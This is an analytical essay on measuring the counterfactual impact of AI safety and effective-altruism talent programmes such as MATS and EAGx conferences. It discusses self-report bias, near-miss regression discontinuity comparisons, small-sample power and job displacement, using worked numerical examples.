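Of the 647 people, only 80 (12.4%) had done another fellowship beforehand, and 72 (11.1%) did one afterwards. In total, 139 (21.5%) had been on at least two. If every fellowship claimed credit for everyone it had trained, the combined count would be at least 786, an overcount of at least 21%. That excludes the student groups, course providers and advisers that might claim the same people.

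Some fellowships come earlier in a career than others. About 20% of ERA's fellows later did another fellowship, and fewer than 10% had done one before. At MATS, about 7% did another afterwards and 15% had done one before. The most common pairs were MATS and SPAR, and GovAI and ERA, with 13 people doing both programmes in each pair.

Clay takes the 12.4% as a sign that fellowships mostly recruit from outside the usual sequence of fellowships. That seems right, but these recruits were not necessarily new to AI safety or EA. A student who had spent three years in an EA group, taken an online course and spoken to 80,000 Hours would still count as having done no previous fellowship.

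The dataset also can't show who would have entered the field anyway. Two fellows with identical profiles, both now at the same safety organisation, could have done very different things without the fellowship. Clay called the answer "The Golden Egg" and asked for help finding it. Nobody seems to have found it, according to *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, which audited 17 programmes and found that none had published a comparison group.

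### Why people misjudge their own alternatives

Respondents know what they were planning when they joined a programme, but plans change, so those plans may not show what they would have done without it. In an invented example, an engineer named Leo leaves a bank in 2022 for a safety fellowship, and three years later he says that without it he would still be at the bank. He is right about what he would have done the following month. But by 2025 he would have read about AI in the news every week, and he can't be sure whether he would have applied to one of the several other fellowships open to him by then.

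Unless the survey specifies which to imagine, some respondents will imagine losing one fellowship and others will imagine losing all of them. Those who imagine losing all of them usually give the programme much more credit.

People's answers may also be biased, even when they try to be honest. Gratitude alone can move an unsure person's answer from "possibly" to "probably". 80,000 Hours' own staff ask most of the questions in its detailed case studies, and the charity recognises that people may tell staff what they want to hear. MATS alumni may need a reference from their mentor or want to return as mentors.

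People who join a programme also tend to be those who would have kept trying without it. Jamie Bernardi, who ran the AI Safety Fundamentals course, said in 2024 that people take such a course because they are already interested, so its organisers can't tell which of the participants' later steps it caused. There is a hint of this in the MATS survey, where 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend, although MATS had been paying $4,800 a month. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* argues that people this motivated are the most likely to have found their own way into alignment research.

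That argument is only partly convincing. After a programme has gone well, it is easy for participants to say they would have worked for nothing. Motivated people may also lack a mentor. A keen graduate in a city with no safety researchers might have tried for two years and then given up. In that case, the programme made a large difference to someone who would have done it unpaid.

People may also give a programme too little credit, since those who succeed may forget how close they came to taking another job. Cotra's check could not have found many such errors, because she went back to people for whom 80,000 Hours had already claimed a lot of credit. Nobody appears to have published interviews checking whether people who gave a programme little credit should have given it more. Exaggeration still seems more likely, since programmes choose which successes to follow up. *How do you decide who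 to advise?* says that 80,000 Hours keeps following up for years only on cases in which it seems to have had a particularly large impact.

### Entering sooner and entering at all

Ryan Kidd of MATS said in a comment on the audit that the programme mainly aims to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, not to be the deciding factor in every hire. On this view, it is no criticism of MATS that many of its fellows would have entered the field eventually. But bringing someone in sooner affects the workforce differently from bringing in someone who would never have come.

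Kidd quotes Jesse Hoogland, one of the founders of the research organisation Timaeus, who thought that something like its research agenda would probably have emerged without MATS, but that the programme brought it forward by more than a year. Marius Hobbhahn, by contrast, says that Apollo Research would not exist without MATS. Suppose that three people worked on the Timaeus agenda in its first year, and that each would otherwise have spent that year in an unrelated job. A one-year acceleration then gave the field three extra years of work. If they would have spent the year on other safety research, the acceleration changed which project they worked on but added no years of work to the field.

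Someone who would never otherwise have joined the field and stays for 30 years adds 30 years of work, as much as 30 people who each start one year sooner. Kidd expects artificial general intelligence within a few years. If work done after the next five years came too late, the new recruit would add only five useful years, while getting someone to start a year sooner would still add one. The case for programmes that mainly speed people up is therefore stronger if time is short, though in this example one new recruit would still add as much as five people who each start a year sooner.

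Counting accelerated careers as new ones also produces an error that grows with time. If a fellowship places 100 people a year who would all have entered the field a year later without it, it can list 500 alumni in safety jobs after five years. But the first four cohorts would have been there by then anyway, so the workforce is only 100 people larger. After ten years the list has grown to 1,000, and the workforce is still only 100 larger.

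People who start sooner can also miss out on skills and contacts they would have gained in the meantime. 80,000 Hours admits that it did not properly account for this when it valued accelerated careers. Suppose Leo enters the field two years early. Had he first spent those two years as a machine learning engineer, he could have done 10% more work in each of his first ten years in the field, which adds up to one extra year of work. His early start therefore adds one year of work to the field instead of two.

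Few published answers are precise enough for this kind of calculation. In the 2024 MATS survey, 10% of alumni said the programme had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. Alumni may have spent the same time on a paper that appeared six months sooner, so the earlier date does not represent six months of extra work. To measure the effect on the workforce, MATS would need to ask when alumni would otherwise have started their first safety job, with "never" as an option.

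### How many trainees already had ties to EA

These results can't be credited to EA community building without knowing how the trainees came to the programmes. None of the sources, which are MATS's published survey results, the assessment of AI Safety Camp and Clay's figures, shows how many people had been involved in EA before they applied. One MATS alumnus called the programme the most significant event of their life apart from reading "the sequences", Yudkowsky's essays on LessWrong. This shows a rationalist background, but only for one person.

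The nearest figure comes from the 2022 user survey of 80,000 Hours, in which 61% of respondents had already heard of EA when they first encountered the charity. The survey covers people who use the charity's career advice, website or podcast, not trainees on a fellowship, and having heard of EA is much less than belonging to an EA group. The figure is more useful for dividing credit within the movement, since it suggests that 80,000 Hours often advises people who first heard of EA through another part of the movement or something like a newspaper article.

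Even a good estimate of how many people a training programme adds to the field would not show how many of them EA groups supplied. Suppose a fellowship takes 100 people, 50 of whom came through EA groups, and adds 20 people to the field. All 20 could be from EA groups, in which case the groups may have been just as necessary as the fellowship. But the people from EA groups may have been so committed to AI safety that they would have entered the field without the fellowship. The 20 would then all be computer scientists with no connection to EA, and EA groups would have supplied none of them, although an EA funder might have paid for their training.

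Programmes could collect most of the missing data when people apply, before gratitude could influence their answers. MATS already asked its roughly 2,200 applicants for summer 2026 about their background and motivation. It could also ask applicants where they first heard of AI safety, whether they have been involved in EA, and what they would do over the next two years if MATS turned them down.

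## Comparing participants with similar people who did not take part

A programme could also look up what its rejected applicants went on to do. Some were nearly as strong as those it admitted, so their careers are better evidence of what participants would have done without the programme than the participants' own guesses are.

Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, audited 17 programmes, including MATS, BlueDot Impact, Talos and Horizon, in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026). She looked for comparisons between participants and similar people who did not take part. She used AI to search what each programme had published, then checked every figure against the live page.

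| What the programme had published | Programmes, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| A comparison group of any kind | 0 |
| Outcome measures chosen before a cohort began | 0 |
| The response rate of the survey behind its results | 2 |
| Caveats alongside its main figure | 2 |
| The full cost per outcome | 1 |

Thomas-Walters estimates that at least $70 million has gone into such programmes, and she found that the best-funded organisations tended to share the fewest details. BlueDot, which has raised $35 million, reported that 25% of graduates "land impactful roles within six months", but did not define such a role or give the number of graduates. AI Safety Camp, which has at most $300,000 a year, was the only one of the 17 to pay for an outside assessment and publish it in full.

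Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that the camp probably commissioned its assessment because it was struggling to raise money, and that richer programmes had less reason to commission one. He added that MATS has the most money of the group and tries to share a lot of data. If he is right, funders could give richer programmes a reason by asking for a comparison group before renewing a grant.

### Replies from MATS and ML4Good

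Kidd also said that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS's impact in detail several times and never shared the results. The funder may therefore know more than the audit could find. But outsiders can't check those investigations, and one reader objected that choosing the best available grants is different from measuring what a programme caused.

Kidd agreed that a capable independent team would be better, but doubted that one would be easy to hire. Judging a programme's effect on AI risk takes expertise in AI safety, he argued, and people in the field disagree about whether some well-known research has been helpful or harmful. That is a good reason to have experts judge the value of alumni's research. Such expertise matters much less for finding out whether alumni work in the field, which a careful evaluator could do without a view on any research agenda.

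Another commenter suggested that MATS fill one cohort by lottery from its best applicants and follow the winners and losers for several years. Kidd thought the drawbacks were too great when advanced AI may be only a few years away. Weaker fellows would waste the time of mentors, who are volunteers and choose their own fellows, and the most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear.

Thomas-Walters answered that urgency is a reason to prefer her proposal, which uses past cohorts and would not require any mentor to accept a different fellow. Her argument is the stronger one, because the 18 months have already passed for a cohort that finished in 2024.

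ML4Good, which runs short AI safety training camps and was not among the 17, responded by publishing an impact assessment it had used in a funding application. ML4Good says it included a response rate, a full cost per outcome and caveats, and tried to account for people who did not reply. The assessment has no comparison group, but ML4Good aims to add one for its next cohort.

### How a near-miss comparison works

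Thomas-Walters proposes that programmes compare applicants just above the admission cutoff with those just below it. The full version of this comparison is called a regression discontinuity design. She says all 17 programmes score their applicants and reject most of them, so they already have half of the data.

Suppose a fellowship scores applicants out of 100 and admits everyone who scores 75 or more. Over several years it has admitted 200 people and rejected 3,000. An evaluator checks which applicants were working full-time on AI safety 18 months after the fellowship's decision.

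| Group | People | In an AI safety job | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone admitted | 200 | 114 | 57% |
| Everyone rejected | 3,000 | 300 | 10% |
| Admitted with 75–79 points | 100 | 52 | 52% |
| Rejected with 70–74 points | 100 | 38 | 38% |

The fellowship's placement rate is 57%, which is 47 percentage points higher than the rate among all the applicants it rejected. Most of that gap exists because the fellows were stronger to begin with. The gap is only 14 percentage points between fellows and rejected applicants who scored within five points of the cutoff, and these two groups are much more alike.

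Even these two groups differ, since the people above the cutoff scored about five points higher on average. If each extra point on the application goes with a one-percentage-point higher chance of a safety job, their higher scores account for 5 of the 14 percentage points between the groups, and the fellowship accounts for the other 9. A regression discontinuity makes this correction by fitting a line to the results on each side of the cutoff and measuring the gap between the two lines at that point.

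Some near-misses will also get in later. According to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, 569 of about 2,200 applicants for summer 2026 (26%) had applied before. The standard correction is

effect of taking part = jump in the share with safety jobs ÷ jump in the share who took part

If 20 of the 100 near-misses joined the fellowship in a later round, participation rises by 80 percentage points at the cutoff instead of 100, and the estimate becomes 9 ÷ 0.8, or about 11 percentage points. This assumes that the fellowship has the same effect on people who start later. The estimate needs no correction for near-misses who go to a different fellowship if the question is what this one adds to a field that already has the others.

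Economists often use this method. *Marginal Returns to Public Universities* (2024) compares applicants to public universities in Texas whose test scores were just above the admission cutoffs with those whose scores were just below. Admission made these students 12 percentage points more likely ever to earn a bachelor's degree and raised their eventual earnings by 8%. The Harvard study of public-service fellowships used a looser version of the method, comparing fellows with finalists.

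### Looking up careers fairly

Thomas-Walters suggests using public records, such as LinkedIn profiles and conference proceedings, instead of a survey. This avoids the bias from successful alumni being the most willing to reply. It may introduce a smaller bias, because programmes list their alumni but not the near-misses, so alumni are easier to find. Suppose each group has 100 people and 40 of them have safety jobs, but a search finds 38 of the 40 alumni and only 32 of the 40 near-misses. The programme would appear to raise the share of people in safety jobs by six percentage points when it had no effect.

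The two groups also need to be compared after the same amount of time. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* reports that 26 of 42 fellows from one cohort had published something within about two years of finishing, compared with 12 of 87 from another cohort within about six months. If a programme compared this year's near-misses with alumni from two years ago, the result would mostly reflect the extra time the alumni had had.

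Kidd says MATS mainly aims to speed people up, so an evaluator could also record how long each person took to find a first safety job. Thomas-Walters thinks this would suit her design well. If the near-misses caught up after three years, the programme helped people start safety careers sooner but didn't create many new ones.

Applicants gave their details to apply to a programme, not to have their careers studied. Thomas-Walters therefore recommends asking past applicants for consent or documenting a legal justification for using their details without it. Thomas-Walters also recommends removing names from the analysis and reporting only group results. Future application forms could include a consent checkbox.

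One commenter worried that a programme could analyse its data privately and publish the results only if they were favourable. To prevent this, Thomas-Walters proposes that programmes publish their definitions and planned analysis before anyone sees the data. Ideally, whoever decides which jobs count would not know which applicants got in.

### Small cohorts and unreliable scores

With 100 people on each side of the cutoff, the 14-point gap in the example has a 95% confidence interval of about 0 to 28 points. With 20 on each side, the interval would run from −17 to 45 points, and a funder could learn almost nothing from it. An evaluator would need roughly 195 people on each side to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 14 points.

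No single cohort is that large. MATS takes about 120 fellows at a time. ARENA, which teaches machine learning engineering for safety work, takes 30, and LASR Labs, a research programme, takes 12 to 16. Only some of these participants are close to a cutoff. Thomas-Walters would prefer to pool applicants from several programmes, but this would produce an average, which could hide one excellent programme among several useless ones. MATS could instead pool its own cohorts, provided the programme had not changed too much between them.

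A commenter who works at the Centre for Effective Altruism feared that if a study was too small to detect a realistic effect, people would conclude that the programmes don't work. Another replied that they would be misreading the result, because failing to detect an effect is not evidence that the effect is zero. The second commenter is right about the statistics, and publishing the whole interval around the estimate would make this misreading less likely.

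MATS also uses more than a single score to choose its fellows. In an analysis of its summer 2026 selection, MATS (2026) reports that it used a composite score to narrow the field to about 600 people. Research teams then ranked those who had applied to them, and MATS made about 120 offers and put another 63 people on a waiting list.

The composite score has a clear cutoff, but people just above it had hardly a better chance of getting in than people just below it, because the teams almost never ranked the lowest scorers among the 600. A useful comparison would therefore have to be between the last person each team took and the next person on its list.

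Thomas-Walters points out that selectors can't judge small differences between applicants very well. She cites a senior researcher who revisited his ratings of 60 junior AI safety researchers. His average rating had barely changed, but individual ratings had typically moved by 1.37 points on a ten-point scale. He had initially rated one of the two strongest performers "below average".

MATS's data support the same conclusion. In *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, application information explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows in three cohorts. According to the analysis, fine ranking within the top fifth is largely guesswork. These figures cover only people who got in, so they probably understate how well applications separate strong candidates from weak ones across the whole pool.

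This unreliability makes selection worse, but it helps the comparison. If chance largely decides who scores just above the line and who scores just below it, the two groups should be similar in most other ways, including motivation. Deliberate adjustments do more damage to the comparison. If staff raise an acquaintance's score from 74 to 76, people above the line will be more likely than those below it to have friends in the field, which probably helps them get jobs.

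A reader who hires technical staff in industry pointed out that panel members can use the same label for different qualities, and that definitions can change when the panel does. A score of 75 in one year might then be equivalent to 68 in the next, so an evaluator who pools cohorts should measure each applicant's distance from the cutoff for the year they applied.

### The strongest participants

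A commenter from ML4Good objected that the comparison would measure the camp's effect on the wrong people. The commenter expects that, in a camp of 15, the best three participants will often do more good than the other 12 combined. Those three are far above the admission cutoff, and no similar applicants were rejected, so the comparison can't show how the camp affected them.

Answering a similar objection, Thomas-Walters said that the most impressive applicants are also the most likely to find a safety job without help, so the programme might make its greatest difference near the cutoff, even though the people there will achieve less on average. She accepted that her method estimates the effect only at the cutoff. That estimate could help a funder decide whether a fellowship should take 70 people instead of 60, but it is less suited to deciding whether the fellowship should exist.

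Her reply may be right about jobs, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. A near-miss comparison would probably count one safety job for Marius Hobbhahn with or without MATS, and it would miss the founding of Apollo Research. For participants like him, a funder would still need detailed case studies like those 80,000 Hours carries out, preferably done by someone outside the programme.

### A controlled study of an EA conference

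Conferences are harder to evaluate than fellowships because they are short and many people attend several. In *Case-control survey of EAGx attendees finds no behavioural or attitudinal changes*, Fodor and Tidmarsh (2024) studied EAGxAustralia, which they had helped to organise. The conference took place in Melbourne in September 2023. They surveyed attendees just before it and again about six months later. They asked the same questions of a comparison group who had not attended, mostly from the conference's mailing list and EA Facebook groups.

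The survey had 20 numerical measures. Respondents reported how many EA events they had attended in the past six months, how many people in EA they knew well enough to ask a favour, and how much they had donated. They also rated the priority of eight causes, including AI risk, and said when they had last done things such as volunteering or applying for a job at an EA organisation.

Sixty-five attendees answered the first survey and 38 of them the second, about 14% of everyone at the conference. The comparison group shrank from 69 to 40. Fodor and Tidmarsh then calculated, for each measure,

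(change among attendees) − (change among non-attendees)

Comparing the change in each group removes any fixed difference between them. This was necessary because, before the conference, attendees already knew an average of 12.9 people in EA well enough to ask a favour, while non-attendees knew 4.9. But the method works only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the conference, which is uncertain because one group seems to contain more students and the other more professionals.

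Attendees and non-attendees did not differ significantly on 19 of the 20 measures. The exception was donations, which rose by 43 Australian dollars among attendees and fell by $1,263 among non-attendees. Fodor and Tidmarsh doubt that the conference caused this. Many Australians give in June, at the end of the tax year, and the first survey covered June while the second did not. Without three donors who probably gave once a year, the gap fell to $341 and was no longer significant.

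The study was small. A reader estimated that it had a 23% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 points on the survey's scales, which could occur if a fifth of attendees moved up one level. It would have needed about 200 people in each group for an 80% chance. Fodor and Tidmarsh could rule out effects larger than about 20% on most measures, but a smaller effect would still matter for a weekend event.

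Another reader thought the study would miss any effect on people who attend regularly. If last year's conference had kept someone involved, that effect would already be in their "before" answers, and a stable result might mean that this year's conference had also kept them involved. This is possible, but it would not explain why the study found no effect for connections made at the event itself, which should have increased the number of people attendees knew.

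The study included no question about whether anyone had taken a job in AI safety. It is decent evidence that an EAGx conference doesn't greatly change the typical attendee within six months, but much weaker evidence about careers. If the conference had led three of its roughly 300 attendees to careers in AI safety, which would be an excellent result, the 38 people who answered both surveys would probably have included none of them.

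A member of the events team at the Centre for Effective Altruism gave much the same response. The team mainly wants attendees to find jobs, collaborators and other opportunities, and suspects that much of the value comes from a few cases. He called the result useful but did not expect it to change the team's view of how conferences work.

The high ranking of EA conferences in Open Philanthropy's 2023 survey is compatible with this result, because conferences could have greatly influenced a few attendees even if most did not change what they were doing.

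Fodor and Tidmarsh suggest a better test for larger events. Organisers could take about 60 borderline applicants, admit half at random and pay both groups to answer a survey six months later. That would remove the worry about comparing students with professionals. Sixty people would still be too few to detect occasional career changes, so organisers would have to repeat the test at many conferences and follow people for longer.

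### Whether someone else would have taken the job

A placement adds a worker to the field only if the person would not have joined it anyway and nobody equally good would have taken the job. A near-miss comparison addresses the first condition but not the second, which depends on the employer's other candidates. None of the 17 programmes had published anything on the second condition.

Suppose a fellowship places 100 people in AI safety jobs, and 40 of them would otherwise have worked outside the field. In 30 of those 40 cases, the employer had an equally good runner-up, who took a job outside the field after being turned down. The fellowship has then added 10 workers to the field. If all 30 runners-up had found other safety jobs, it would have added 40.

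Competition for jobs can also distort the near-miss comparison. In the earlier example, 52 people just above the cutoff and 38 just below it had safety jobs, 90 in total. Suppose employers had only 90 openings for people like these, and the fellowship merely affected who got them. Without the fellowship, each group might have filled 45. The comparison would still show a gap of 14 points, even though the fellowship had not increased the number of people in safety jobs.

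How often this happens depends on which jobs are hard to fill. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, mostly about technical work. They described many talented junior researchers and too few senior people to supervise them. Even organisations with money can't grow quickly, because each senior researcher can guide only a few juniors well, so these organisations look for people who need little supervision. A few large organisations could have supervised more staff but had headcount limits.

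Technical organisations wanted people who could run experiments quickly on an existing research agenda. They expected AI to take over more of this work within two to five years, so that they would need fewer juniors for it and more people who could choose good research questions. The leading AI companies require years of software engineering experience for jobs that turn safety research into working products, and they often fill these jobs from existing staff. Policy employers struggled to find people with both technical knowledge and experience of how government works.

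The report summarizes impressions from interviews and has no figures on vacancies. It includes fewer interviews about policy, so its conclusions there are less certain. But MATS mainly trains junior researchers and had no obvious reason to exaggerate how many of them there are.

Other evidence that Thomas-Walters cites fits this account. Weronika Żurek, who reviewed the field's shortages, estimated that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows would finish research programmes in 2026, about twice the narrow estimate of the whole workforce in 2025. Many will leave the field or do a second fellowship, but employers filling a junior post will often have another good candidate.

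Employers who are short of senior staff may lack people with both long experience and a record in AI safety that someone they trust can vouch for. The hiring managers MATS spoke to put more weight on having worked with a candidate, or on a trusted colleague's recommendation, than on publications or interviews. The shortage does not seem to come from a lack of experienced people who want to join. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on interviews with 18 experienced professionals who were making substantial efforts to enter the field.

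Fellowships help employers screen candidates, because a mentor can observe someone for months and then recommend them. If a fellow gets a job this way ahead of an equally able stranger, the field gains no worker, but the employer saves time and avoids a risky hire. Thomas-Walters agreed with a reader that this screening is a benefit even when a programme adds nobody to the field, and suggested asking hiring managers what they would have spent to find the same person.

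Programmes can also create jobs. Apollo's posts did not exist before Hobbhahn founded it, so without Apollo no runner-up would have filled them, although its donors might have paid for other safety jobs instead. Someone who learns to supervise others also makes room for more junior staff. So a fellowship that trains one future research leader may add more to the workforce than one that places ten people in junior posts with plenty of applicants.

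Employers could supply most of the missing evidence by recording, for each hire, who the other finalists were and what the employer would have done if the successful candidate had not applied. Thomas-Walters also suggests collecting data on how long vacancies stay open, how often employers advertise them again and why searches fail. If a senior post had stayed open for a year before an alumnus took it, the programme would have a much stronger claim to have made a difference than if 300 people had applied.

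### Influences with no cutoff

With enough applicants, a near-miss comparison could establish whether offering someone a place on a particular programme made them more likely to be working in AI safety 18 months later. The result would apply only to people near the cutoff, in a period when certain other programmes were available. That is close to what a funder needs to know when deciding whether to enlarge a fellowship.

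This comparison can't measure the effect of two decades of EA writing, groups and friendships, partly because both groups have had the same influences. Suppose that 30 of the 38 people just below the cutoff who have safety jobs would never have heard of the field without EA, and that the same is true of 30 of the 52 people just above it. The comparison would treat all 38 as people who would have entered the field anyway, because they did so without the fellowship, but most of them would not have entered it without EA. A fellowship could therefore have no effect even if EA had supplied most of its alumni and most of the people it rejected.

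Many of these influences also had no application process, so there are no rejected applicants to compare with the people they influenced. Neel Nanda came across EA through a fan fiction he read at 14, and there is no record of similar teenagers who nearly read it. Catherine Brewer's friends in Oxford may have led her to take AI safety seriously sooner, but there was no admission cutoff that a similar person narrowly missed.

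Researchers could compare universities where an EA group started early with similar ones where it started late. But a group usually starts because keen students are already there, and those students might have gone into AI safety without the group. Even a perfect comparison would show only the effect of a local group on people who could already find EA online.
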